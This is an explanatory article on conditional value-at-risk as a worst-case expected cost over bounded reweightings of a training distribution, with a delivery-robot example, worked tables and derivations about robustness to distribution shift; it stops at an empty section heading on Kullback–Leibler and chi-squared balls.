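# CVaR as a worst-case expected cost over reweighted distributions, and how far that makes a system robust to distribution shift

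## What CVaR measures and what a robustness claim must specify

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, summarizes an uncertain cost by its average in the worst fraction of cases. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) introduced the name in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, along with a technique for choosing portfolios whose worst losses are small. They noted that the technique would also work outside finance. Engineers have since applied CVaR to reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many texts call the same quantity expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two are the same.

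In use, a learned system rarely encounters exactly the mix of situations it was trained and tested on, a difference called distribution shift. CVaR has a reputation as a safeguard against this shift because it also equals the highest expected cost under any distribution that multiplies each training probability by at most a fixed factor.

### Cost, quantile and tail

A cost C is a number assigned to an outcome, and a higher cost is worse. The outcome may be a single prediction or a robot's whole run. The training distribution P is the probability distribution over outcomes from which the training or evaluation data come, and the deployment distribution Q is the one the system meets in use. Because the outcome is uncertain, so is its cost. The expected cost, or mean, E[C] is the sum of all possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

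Let F(z) be the probability that the cost is at most z. The quantile at level u, written F⁻¹(u), is the smallest cost z for which F(z) is at least u, so the quantile at level 0.5 is a median. The two measures defined next depend on a tail fraction α, which is the share of worst outcomes we care about.

VaR = F⁻¹(1 − α), the smallest z with F(z) ≥ 1 − α

CVaR = (1/α) × the integral of F⁻¹(u) for u from 1 − α to 1

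Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. CVaR is the average cost within that fraction. A smaller α gives a more cautious measure.

The running example has three outcomes. For instance, a delivery robot's run could end cleanly, with a damaged parcel, or with a collision.

| Outcome | Cost | Probability under P | F(cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
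| Damaged parcel | 10 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Collision | 100 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The mean is 0.90 × 0 + 0.07 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.7. VaR at α = 0.05 is the lowest cost at which F reaches 0.95. F is 0.90 at cost 0 and 0.97 at cost 10, so VaR is 10. CVaR is the mean cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. Collisions make up three percentage points of that 5% and damaged parcels the remaining two, so CVaR is (0.03 × 100 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = 3.2 / 0.05 = 64.

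That sum includes only two of the seven percentage points of damaged parcels, because the edge of the tail falls inside a block of outcomes with the same cost. A formula that ignores this split gives the wrong answer. Averaging every outcome at or above VaR gives 3.7 / 0.10 = 37, and averaging only the outcomes strictly above it gives 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, settled how to treat such cases. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, express the answer as a weighted average of VaR and the mean cost beyond it. Here the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so CVaR is again 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64.

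*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) presents the average cost at or above VaR as if it always equalled the quantile formula. The two are equal for costs that vary continuously, but they differ by 27 in the running example. The difference matters in practice because safety costs are often counts of violations, which take few distinct values.

At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the mean, 3.7. CVaR rises as α shrinks, reaching 100 at α = 0.03 and staying there for smaller α. This value is the essential maximum, the highest cost under P excluding outcomes of probability zero.

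The meaning of α varies across the literature. Acerbi and Tasche use it for the tail fraction, as here. Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 in this example. Some recent robotics papers also use it for the confidence level, including *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) mixes the two conventions within a single definition. It describes VaR in words as the quantile at level 1 − α, but the formula beside it gives the quantile at level α. Taken literally, that formula would make VaR 0 in the running example.

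### Why designers limit the tail

Safe reinforcement learning involves a reward to maximise and a separate cost to limit. In the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode (one complete run) stays within a budget.

A budget on the mean suits costs that even out over many runs, such as fuel, but it suits injuries badly. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a constraint on a structure's safety and asks "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The mean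 is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming also found this problem in trained policies, though less often than their paper's title might suggest. They ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks and evaluated each trained policy over 100 new episodes, taking the average cost of the ten costliest as CVaR at α = 0.1. The cost budget was 25, and CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget in all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report. In eight of the nine, the mean cost was also over budget, so the mean alone would have revealed a problem. Only Constrained Policy Optimization, on the easiest of the tabulated tasks, had a mean cost within budget and a CVaR above it. Averaged over three training runs, its mean cost was 19 and its CVaR was 139. It also did little of its task, with a return of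 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

A limit on the mean does restrain the tail a little. If costs cannot be negative, the worst fraction α of outcomes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. Keswani and colleagues derive a bound of this form, with an added term for estimation error. In the running example the bound is 3.7 / 0.05 = 74, not far above the true 64. But for a mean budget of 25 and α = 0.1 it is 250, which is too loose to be a useful safety limit. The mean is also a weak training signal for controlling the tail. Many algorithms enforce the budget through a penalty weight that rises or falls with the gap between mean cost and budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with equal means produce equal gaps, however differently their costs are spread.

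Limiting VaR instead would cap the probability of exceeding the budget, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, regard as a natural way to write a safety requirement. But VaR does not measure how severe the worst outcomes are. If a collision in the running example cost 10,000 instead of 100, VaR would still be 10, while CVaR would rise from 64 to 6,004. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so keeping CVaR within budget also keeps VaR within budget, which means that at most a fraction α of outcomes can exceed the budget.

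At the other extreme, a designer could cap the essential maximum of the cost. Rockafellar objects that every design may fail this test for a structure facing storms or earthquakes. CVaR lies between the mean and the maximum, and α sets how close it is to each. A cap on CVaR still permits single episodes over budget, as long as the average cost of the worst episodes stays below the budget.

*BCPPO* (2026) addresses the weakness of averages without using CVaR. It keeps the limit on mean cost and adds a penalty wherever several separately trained cost estimates disagree. Some of those estimates are based on little data because the events are rare, and any measure of the tail has the same problem.

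### Distributions other than P

So far we have assumed that P is correct and that only the outcome is uncertain. Under distribution shift, P itself is wrong. For example, the robot might move to a busier site where collisions happen twice as often.

| Outcome | Cost | P | Q | Density ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Damaged parcel | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |
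| Collision | 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2 |

The density ratio of an outcome is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. For continuous outcomes, it is a ratio of probability densities, hence the name. Under this Q, the expected cost is 0.07 × 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.7, compared with 3.7 under P.

Nobody knows Q in advance, so a guarantee has to hold for a set of candidate distributions, called an uncertainty set or ambiguity set. One such set contains every distribution over the three outcomes that makes none of them more than three times as likely as P does. The busier site is in this set because its highest ratio to P is 2. A site where collisions have probability 0.12 is not, because the ratio for collisions is 4. CVaR's uncertainty set is defined the same way, but with a limit of 1/α on the ratio, which is 20 at α = 0.05.

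Confusion over α causes the most serious errors here. Rockafellar uses α for the confidence level but prints the cap as 1/α instead of 1/(1 − α). A reader who puts 0.95 into the printed formula gets a cap of about 1.05, which allows almost no distribution shift.

A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability or density. P's support has three outcomes. If the new site, with distribution Q, also has a staircase, and the robot falls down it in one run in a hundred at a cost of 1,000, those falls add 10 to the expected cost. P gives them probability zero, so the density ratio of Q to P is not finite there, and the set of reweighted distributions excludes Q under any finite cap on the ratio.

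### The three parts of a robustness claim

A claim that a system is robust to distribution shift can be checked only if it specifies a set of distributions, a quantity, and a number that the quantity stays below for every distribution Q in the set. It must also specify what is assumed not to change.

A robustness claim must first specify the set of distributions it covers, because the rest of the claim has no definite meaning without it. Any system is robust over a set that contains only P, but hardly any is robust over the set of all distributions. It also helps to describe the set in terms that someone who knows the deployment site can judge. For example, a warehouse manager can dispute the claim that no kind of incident becomes more than twenty times as common.

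A bound on expected cost under Q does not limit the cost of any single run, or CVaR under Q. A system can have a tolerable mean cost in deployment and an intolerable tail, just as it can under P. Anyone who also wants to bound the tail under Q has to specify that and will need a stronger guarantee.

Of the things a robustness claim must specify, people most often omit what it holds fixed. This includes the system and the way outcomes are scored. In reinforcement learning, the policy, the starting conditions and the behaviour of the environment together produce the distribution of episodes, so a retrained policy has a new P and the old CVaR figure no longer describes it. Scoring matters because if collisions at the new site are just as frequent but twice as harmful, the expected cost rises from 3.7 to 6.7 even though every density ratio in the table equals 1. Describing outcomes more finely,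 so that a collision with a forklift and a collision with a person count as different events, can fix this, but collisions with a person may then lie outside the support of P.

A complete claim for the running example would be that the expected cost of this policy, scored as in testing, is at most 64 under every Q that makes no outcome more than twenty times as likely as P does. This is true if the probabilities in the table are exact, but in practice they are estimates from a limited number of runs.

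If P is correct, 64 is the average cost of the worst one run in twenty. It is also a ceiling on the average cost of all runs when P is wrong, provided the true distribution is one of the allowed reweightings of P. Chow and colleagues present both interpretations and recommend CVaR as a "unified framework" for handling variable costs and uncertain models. The second interpretation rests on a theorem. Rockafellar explains that every risk measure in a well-behaved class, called coherent, equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not and has no such set.

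The theorem does not establish that the set contains the shifts a deployed system will meet, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Sarykalin and colleagues, who generally favour CVaR, warn that it describes extreme risks adequately only if the tail losses are estimated correctly, and that with a badly modelled tail it can do worse than VaR on new data. Yet anyone who uses CVaR to guard against errors in P must compute it from P, and mostly from the tail, where the data are least informative.

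## Computing CVaR as the worst reweighting of the training distribution

The ceiling of 64 on the delivery robot's expected cost comes from an identity between an average over a tail and a maximum over distributions. Write ξ for the density ratio of Q to P, so that Q multiplies the probability of each outcome by its weight ξ. The expected cost under Q is then E_P[ξC], the mean under P of weight times cost, and the identity is

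CVaR = the maximum of E_P[ξC] over all weights with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E_P[ξ] = 1

The condition E_P[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the upper limit on ξ is the ratio cap. A distribution that reaches the maximum is a worst-case reweighting. Rockafellar traces the result to an earlier working paper with colleagues. For finitely many outcomes, the proof is short and also gives a method for finding the worst weights.

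### Filling the costliest outcomes first

Suppose outcome i has probability p_i under P and q_i under Q. The ratio cap requires q_i ≤ p_i/α, or equivalently αq_i ≤ p_i. The values αq_i add up to α, so every allowed Q is a slice of P with total probability α, scaled up by 1/α. The expected cost under Q is the average cost within that slice. This average is highest when the slice contains the worst fraction α of outcomes, and its value is then CVaR.

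A greedy procedure finds this slice:

1. Sort the outcomes from costliest to cheapest.
2. Give each outcome in turn its full allowance p_i/α, for as long as the total stays at or below 1.
3. Give the first outcome that does not fit whatever probability is left, and give the remaining outcomes none.

No allowed distribution has a higher expected cost. An allowed distribution Q cannot be the worst if it leaves a higher-cost outcome below its cap while giving some probability to a lower-cost one. Moving a small probability ε from the lower-cost outcome to the higher-cost one would keep Q within the cap and raise its expected cost by ε times the difference in cost.

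In the running example at α = 0.05, the cap is 20.

| Outcome | Cost | P | Allowance (20 × P) | Worst-case Q | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 100 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Damaged parcel | 10 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 5.71 |
| Clean run | 0 | 0.90 | 18.00 | 0 | 0 |

The worst reweighting gives collisions their maximum probability, 0.60. The cap for damaged parcels is 1.40, but only 0.40 of the probability remains, so they get 0.40 and clean runs get 0. The expected cost is 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 = 64.

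The cost of a damaged parcel equals the quantile, so the slice contains only some of the damaged parcels (0.02/0.07, or about 29%), and their density ratio falls between 0 and the cap. Acerbi and Tasche build this fraction into their formula for expected shortfall, using a function that equals 1 for costs above the quantile, 0 for costs below it, and the required fraction at the quantile itself. Dividing this function by α gives the worst weights in the table.

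If several outcomes share the cost at the quantile, the worst-case reweighting is not unique. For example, if crushed and soaked parcels both cost 10, the remaining 0.40 of probability can go to either kind or to both, within their allowances. The expected cost is 64 in every case.

Because the weights can depend on cost alone, an evaluator can compute the bound from a list of costs and their probabilities, without knowing what the next site looks like or which of its features will differ. For the same reason, the calculation does not describe the shift. It produces a distribution in which 60% of runs end in a collision and none end cleanly, but it does not identify a site, weather or traffic pattern that would cause this.

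For a sample of n equally weighted runs, the cap on each run's weight is 1/(αn). *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR directly as the maximum weighted average cost under this cap. With 100 test runs and α = 0.05, a run's weight can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.20, so the five highest-cost runs share all the weight equally. With 90 runs, the tail contains 4.5 runs, so the four highest-cost runs get a weight of 0.222 each and the fifth gets half as much.

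### How the worst case changes with α

| α | Ratio cap | Clean run | Damaged parcel | Collision | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 7.4 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 64 |
| 0.03 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The three middle columns give the worst-case probabilities. At α = 1 no weight can exceed 1 and the weights must average 1, so every weight equals 1 and the only allowed distribution is P. As α falls, the worst case moves probability toward costlier outcomes. At α = 0.03 a collision is certain in the worst case, and lowering α further changes nothing. Rockafellar gives the same two limits, the mean and the essential maximum, for distributions in general.

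CVaR varies continuously with α between these limits, as Acerbi and Tasche proved for any distribution with a finite mean tail, whereas VaR can jump. In the running example, lowering α from 0.101 to 0.099 raises VaR from 0 to 10 but CVaR only from 36.6 to 37.3. Changing the third decimal of α therefore has little effect on CVaR, though halving α from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it from 37 to 64. The choice of α depends on the shifts one expects.

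### The same number as a minimum

The search for the worst Q is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns q_i. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual minimises an upper bound on the expected cost.

Pick any number w, and write (x)+ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For every allowed Q,

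Σ q_i c_i = w + Σ q_i (c_i − w)

≤ w + Σ q_i (c_i − w)+

≤ w + (1/α) Σ p_i (c_i − w)+

The first inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero cannot lower the sum. The second uses the cap q_i ≤ p_i/α. The last line does not depend on Q, so it bounds the expected cost under every allowed distribution.

Now set w to VaR and let Q be the greedy solution. It gives no probability to outcomes cheaper than VaR, so the first inequality becomes an equality. It gives every outcome costlier than VaR its full allowance, so the second becomes an equality too. The lowest upper bound and the highest expected cost therefore coincide:

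CVaR = the minimum over w of w + E_P[(C − w)+]/α

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved it in 2000 for costs whose distribution has no jumps, and in 2002 they extended the theory of CVaR to discrete costs such as the robot's. They also showed that the minimizing values of w form an interval, often a single point, whose left end is VaR.

At w = 10, the running example gives 10 + (0.03 × 90)/0.05 = 10 + 54 = 64, as before. Other choices of w give higher figures:

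| w | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w + E_P[(C − w)+]/α | 74 | 69 | 64 | 68 | 100 |

The figure at w = 0 is the mean divided by α, the loose bound that needs only the mean cost. The figure at w = 100 is the essential maximum. A poor guess at VaR makes the bound looser but never invalid, as long as the probabilities under P are right. At α = 0.10, every w from 0 to 10 gives the minimum, 37.

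The dual also gives the rate at which the worst expected cost rises as an outcome's cap is raised. This rate is (c_i − w)+, which is 90 for collisions at w = 10. If the cap on the probability of collisions were 0.61 instead of 0.60, the extra 0.01 would come from damaged parcels, and the worst expected cost would rise by 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. The rate for damaged parcels is 0 because their probability is below their cap.

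The formula helps a designer mainly by replacing a maximum with a minimum. Choosing the system with the lowest CVaR means minimising, over designs, a maximum over distributions. With the formula, the designer can minimise over the design and w together. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint problem has the same solutions, and that it is convex when the cost is a convex function of the design and the permitted designs form a convex set. Any local minimum is then also a global one. When P is available only through samples, the designer replaces the expectation with an average over the samples. If, in addition, the cost is linear in the design, as it is for an investment portfolio, and the constraints are linear, the problem becomes a linear program.

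### When the cost is pass or fail

Many evaluations record only whether a run failed. Give a failure cost 1 and a success cost 0, and let p be the probability of failure under P. The worst-case reweighting multiplies that probability by 1/α or raises it to 1, whichever is lower, so

CVaR = min(1, p/α)

Zhai and colleagues derive this for classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label. Limiting CVaR to at most d, for d below 1, is then the same as requiring p ≤ αd. With α = 0.05 and d = 0.2, for example, the failure rate must be at most 1%. The CVaR limit still guarantees that at most 20% of runs will fail if no outcome becomes more than twenty times as likely, but that figure is just 1% multiplied by 20. For pass-or-fail costs, a CVaR limit is therefore only a stricter limit on the ordinary failure rate.

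CVaR also can't distinguish between systems once p reaches α. At α = 0.05, a system that fails in 5% of runs and one that fails in 50% both have a CVaR of 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that, among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. The two criteria select exactly the same classifiers if that error rate is below α. If it is α or more, every available classifier has a CVaR of 1, so minimising CVaR doesn't favour any of them.

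Other uncertainty sets lead to the same result. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) covers sets that limit an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far Q is from P. Its proof uses the fact that the worst-case error rate depends on the model only through the ordinary error rate. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to quantiles and to tilted risk, which puts exponentially more weight on higher costs. The single number p determines the whole distribution of a pass-or-fail cost, so minimising p also minimises any measure that never falls as p rises. Minimising a measure that does fall as p rises can lead to a worse system. For example, the variance of a pass-or-fail cost is p(1 − p), which is as small for a system that almost always fails as for one that almost never does.

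When the cost reflects how severe each failure is, CVaR can again differ between robots with the same failure rate. The robot in the running example fails in 10% of runs, counting both damaged parcels and collisions. A second robot that damages parcels in 3% of runs and collides in 7% has the same failure rate, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100, compared with 64 for the first robot.

Zhai and colleagues propose another solution, which is to pick a classifier at random for each input. Their example has five classifiers, each 90% accurate, arranged so that at least four of the five are right on every input. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. When one of the five is picked at random for each input, no input has an expected error above 0.2, so CVaR falls to 0.2 although average accuracy is still 90%. The CVaR is 0.2 only if the errors are averaged over the classifiers before the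 worst inputs are found. Taking the CVaR of each classifier first and then averaging gives 1 again. Their text describes taking the CVaR first, but their formula for the combined classifier averages first.

The improvement is real if deployment changes which inputs arrive and the random choice remains independent of them. It does not reduce the number of mistakes under P. If each realised answer is counted as the outcome, the failure rate is still 10% and the CVaR is still 1.

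### Coherence and the set behind it

The identity belongs to a wider theory. A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain cost, and Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that such a measure should have. They called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of costs, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity:** if one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either.
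- **Translation:** adding a fixed amount to the cost of every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- **Scaling:** multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of the sum of two costs is at most the sum of their risks.

The highest expected cost over any set of distributions has these properties. Expectations under a single distribution satisfy the first three, and taking the maximum preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the maximum for the sum evaluates both costs under the same distribution, whereas the separate maxima can use a different distribution for each cost.

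The converse, that every coherent measure comes from such a set, is harder to prove. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Artzner and colleagues and a 2002 paper by Delbaen, and note that it needs a technical continuity condition. In Rockafellar's version, exactly one such set is closed and convex, meaning it includes its limits and all mixtures of its members. Anyone who chooses a coherent risk measure therefore also chooses an uncertainty set, at least implicitly.

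VaR has no such set because it can violate subadditivity. Suppose two robots operate independently, each with a 4% chance of a collision costing 100 and no other costs. At α = 0.05, VaR is 0 for each robot. The chance that at least one collides is 7.8%, so VaR for their combined cost is 100. This is impossible for a worst-case expectation, because if every distribution in the set gives each robot an expected cost of 0, the expected total is also 0. CVaR is 80 for each robot and 103 for the pair.

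The quantile needs careful treatment because the shortcut of averaging every outcome at or above VaR is not subadditive in general, as Acerbi and Tasche point out. The shortcut is therefore not coherent, and it does not give the worst-case expected cost over any fixed uncertainty set. In the running example it gives 37 at α = 0.05, which is a valid ceiling for a ratio cap of 10, as the entry for α = 0.10 in the earlier table shows. A team that reports 37 as the ceiling for a cap of 20 overstates the cap by a factor of two.

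CVaR can also be derived by starting from the set of distributions. In *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Shida and Ito (2025) consider all distributions whose density ratio to a reference distribution is at most 1 + d. They show that minimising the worst expected cost over this "density-ratio ball" is equivalent to minimising CVaR at confidence level d/(1 + d), which corresponds to α = 1/(1 + d). A cap of 20 means d = 19 and α = 0.05. Their theorem refers to "some" CVaR function because they define CVaR by the shortcut, which does not split outcomes at the quantile. The required function lies between the average at or above VaR and the average strictly above it, and it equals CVaR under the definition that splits the outcome.

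Their paper also shows that a different set of reweightings gives a different measure. If we limit the root-mean-square distance of the density ratios from 1 to d, instead of capping each ratio, the worst expected cost is the mean plus d standard deviations, provided all the weights stay positive and the result stays below the maximum cost. For the running example with d = 1, this is 3.7 + 17.1 = 20.8. The ceilings of 20.8 and 64 apply to different sets of shifts, so neither is more correct.

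Coherence is thus a weak recommendation for a risk measure. Rockafellar gives the example of a measure that depends on only one possible outcome. It is coherent, and its uncertainty set contains a single distribution, under which that outcome is certain. If the chosen outcome is a clean run, the delivery robot's risk under this measure is 0.

A more useful variation averages the mean and CVaR, which gives a coherent measure because, by Rockafellar's result, any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. Equal weights give (3.7 + 64)/2 = 33.85 for the robot. The corresponding set contains every distribution that is half P and half some reweighting of P within the cap of 20. This set suits someone with reason to believe that at least half of the robot's runs will come from the same mix as in testing. Without such a reason, the measure's coherence does not make 33.85 a better-founded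 ceiling than 64.

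## Choosing the tail fraction from the shifts expected

A warehouse manager may find it hard to say whether a ratio cap of 20 is generous or strict, but easier to judge how small a part of the test data could come to dominate in use. A cap of 20 covers the case where any part making up at least 5% of the test data becomes all of the data in use. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use this correspondence to train models that do well on every subpopulation above a minimum size, without knowing which ones will matter.

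### The cap as a minimum group size

A distribution Q stays within the ratio cap 1/α exactly when

P = αQ + (1 − α)R for some distribution R

On this reading, P is a mixture in which a fraction α of training outcomes come from the subpopulation Q and the rest come from R.

To prove this, first suppose that P = αQ + (1 − α)R. R has no negative probabilities, so αQ is at most P for every outcome, and dividing by α gives the cap Q ≤ P/α. Conversely, if Q is within the cap and α is below 1, let R = (P − αQ)/(1 − α). The cap makes every value of R non-negative, and the values add up to (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1, so R is a distribution and P is the required mixture. For a subpopulation with a share larger than α, the maximum ratio of Q to P is below 1/α, so CVaR at α covers it too.

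The members of a subpopulation in this sense need not share any recognisable feature. In the running example at α = 0.05, the worst subpopulation consists of all the collisions and two-sevenths of the damaged parcels. The remainder, R, is 94.7% clean runs and 5.3% damaged parcels.

### From an expected shift to α

If a group has share s in training and share t in deployment, and the mix of outcomes within the group stays the same, its density ratio is t/s. To cover a shift that affects several groups, α must be at most the smallest s/t among them.

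For example, suppose 2% of the delivery robot's test runs take place at a loading dock.

| Expected shift | Largest ratio | α | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run is at the dock | 50 | 0.02 | 100 |
| The dock's share rises to 10% and the rest shrinks in proportion | 5 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| As above, and night runs go from half to all of the dock's runs | 10 | 0.1 | 37 |

The last row shows that ratios multiply when the mix inside a group also changes. They also multiply across features. If night runs become three times as common and wet runs four times as common, wet nights become twelve times as common, provided darkness and rain are independent both before and after the shift. If wet nights were rarer in testing than independence implies, the ratio could be higher. No positive α covers a group that was absent from training.

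The 18.5 in the second row is a valid ceiling, but it ignores part of what we know. A cap of 5 would let clean runs fall from 90% to 50%, whereas under the expected shift no outcome becomes less than 0.918 times as likely (0.90/0.98). Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the worst expected cost when every density ratio lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

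L × mean + (1 − L) × CVaR at tail fraction (1 − L)/(U − L)

With L = 0.918 and U = 5, the tail fraction is 0.02 and the ceiling is 0.918 × 3.7 + 0.082 × 100, or about 11.6. This is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, like the one that gave 33.85 earlier, but here a stated shift determines the weights.

Designers often cannot list the groups, or lack records of which runs belong to which. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that CVaR is still an upper bound on the expected cost in every group if α is the smallest group's share, even when groups overlap. The bound also holds for any mixture of the groups, because the mixture's expected cost is a weighted average of theirs.

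The smallest share may be a guess. If costs cannot be negative, a wrong guess does limited damage, because the worst α/2 of outcomes contribute no more to the mean than the worst α. Halving α therefore at most doubles CVaR.

### Why the ceiling exceeds the cost of real groups

CVaR selects outcomes by the cost that occurred, including any part due to luck. Suppose the robot's accidents are pure chance, with the same probabilities on every route, at every hour and in all weather. Then any group of runs defined before they start has an expected cost of 3.7. CVaR at α = 0.05 is still 64, because it averages over the runs that happened to go badly.

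Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data that have one input, X. In 15% of cases, X is negative and the target is exactly |X|. In the other 85%, X is positive and the target is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A line through the origin with slope 1 fits the majority as well as any line can. Its average absolute error is 1 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority.

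At α = 0.15, CVaR of the individual errors for this line is about 1.90. Roughly three-quarters of the tail consists of majority cases whose noise happened to be large. No group that makes up 15% of cases and can be identified from X has an average error above 1.16. The upper bound of 1.90 is valid, but Duchi and colleagues show that minimizing it directs training toward noise that no model could predict instead of toward the minority.

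Errors in the records have the same effect. If the robot's log lists 1% of all runs as collisions when they were clean, the mean rises from 3.7 to 4.7, but CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 64 to 82. Zhai and colleagues make the same point about mislabelled and anomalous training examples, which are more common in the costliest part of a dataset than in the whole.

### Reweighting inputs only

Duchi and colleagues' remedy is to let the distribution of inputs change but keep the distribution of cost given each input fixed. An input X describes the situation before the outcome is known, such as the location, hour or weather. Let m(X) be the average cost given the input. The worst expected cost over all input distributions within the ratio cap is then the CVaR of m(X). This can't exceed the CVaR of the realised cost, because every allowed reweighting of inputs is also an allowed reweighting of outcomes,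 so the maximum is over a subset of the same distributions.

Suppose the robot's only input is location. At the dock, 30% of runs end in a collision and 20% damage a parcel, so the average cost there is 32. Elsewhere the average is 3.12, which keeps the overall mean at 3.7.

| Deployment | α | CVaR of realised cost | CVaR of average cost by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run at the dock | 0.02 | 100 | 32 |
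| 10% of runs at the dock | 0.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 |

The last column equals the true expected cost after each shift because there are only two locations. With more inputs, it would again be an upper bound on that cost, though it would still exclude random variation in outcomes.

The lower figures also assume that the average cost for a given input is the same in deployment as in training. A new, slippery floor at the dock would violate this assumption, even if the share of dock runs stayed the same. Duchi and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when people assign labels by looking at the input, but doubtful when unrecorded causes differ between groups. Their example of the doubtful case is using the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend, when income and location also matter but are missing from the data.

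Duchi and colleagues relax the assumption by letting unrecorded causes change the average cost for any input by at most δ. Adding δ to the input-only figure then gives a valid ceiling. If the state of the floor can change the average cost at either location by up to 5, the ceiling for an all-dock deployment rises from 32 to 37. They also derive a training method that moves from input-only reweighting towards full reweighting as δ grows.

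Choosing which inputs to record involves the same compromise. A coarser description averages out more luck and gives a lower ceiling, but it assumes that more stays fixed. For instance, recording only the location assumes that the mix of night and day runs at each location won't change. If the description is so fine that each input occurs only once, then without further assumptions the calculation again gives the CVaR of the realised cost. Duchi and colleagues recommend repeated measurements where possible, such as labels from several people for the same item. Otherwise they assume that the average cost changes smoothly with the input.

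Their simulations suggest that the input-only approach tolerates a poor guess at α. They trained with α = 0.3 on data in which the minority group made up only 15%, then tested on worst-case groups of various sizes. The error was at most 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups.

### Limiting the tail after a shift

So far the ceilings apply to the expected cost under Q. Someone who also wants to limit the tail under Q can still use CVaR under P, with a smaller tail fraction. If Q ranges over all distributions with a density ratio of at most 1/β to P, then

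the highest CVaR at level α under Q = CVaR at level αβ under P

CVaR at level α under Q is the highest expected cost over distributions Q′ whose ratio to Q is at most 1/α. Ratios multiply, so the ratio of Q′ to P is at most 1/(αβ). The left side therefore cannot exceed the right.

To show equality, let Q′ be the worst distribution within the cap 1/(αβ). We need a distribution Q that is at least αQ′ and at most P/β for every outcome. The cap on Q′ makes αQ′ no larger than P/β. The values of αQ′ add up to α, which is at most 1, and those of P/β add up to 1/β, which is at least 1. Some weighted average of the two therefore adds up to exactly 1, and this average is the Q we need.

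The rule holds in the running example for α = 0.10 and β = 0.5. The worst distribution with a cap of 2 has 80% clean runs, 14% damaged parcels and 6% collisions. The costliest 10% of its runs are the 6% with collisions and another 4% with damaged parcels, so its CVaR is (0.06 × 100 + 0.04 × 10)/0.10 = 64, which equals the CVaR at α = 0.05 under P.

The 64 therefore bounds the mean cost when no outcome becomes more than 20 times as likely, the average of the worst half when the limit is 10 times, and the average of the worst tenth when the limit is 2 times. But guarding against both a shift and a tail soon makes the bound depend on very rare events. Bounding the average cost of the worst 5% of runs after a fivefold rise in the dock's share, from 2% to 10%, requires α = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 under P. In the running example, CVaR at that level equals the essential maximum, 100.

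### Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared balls

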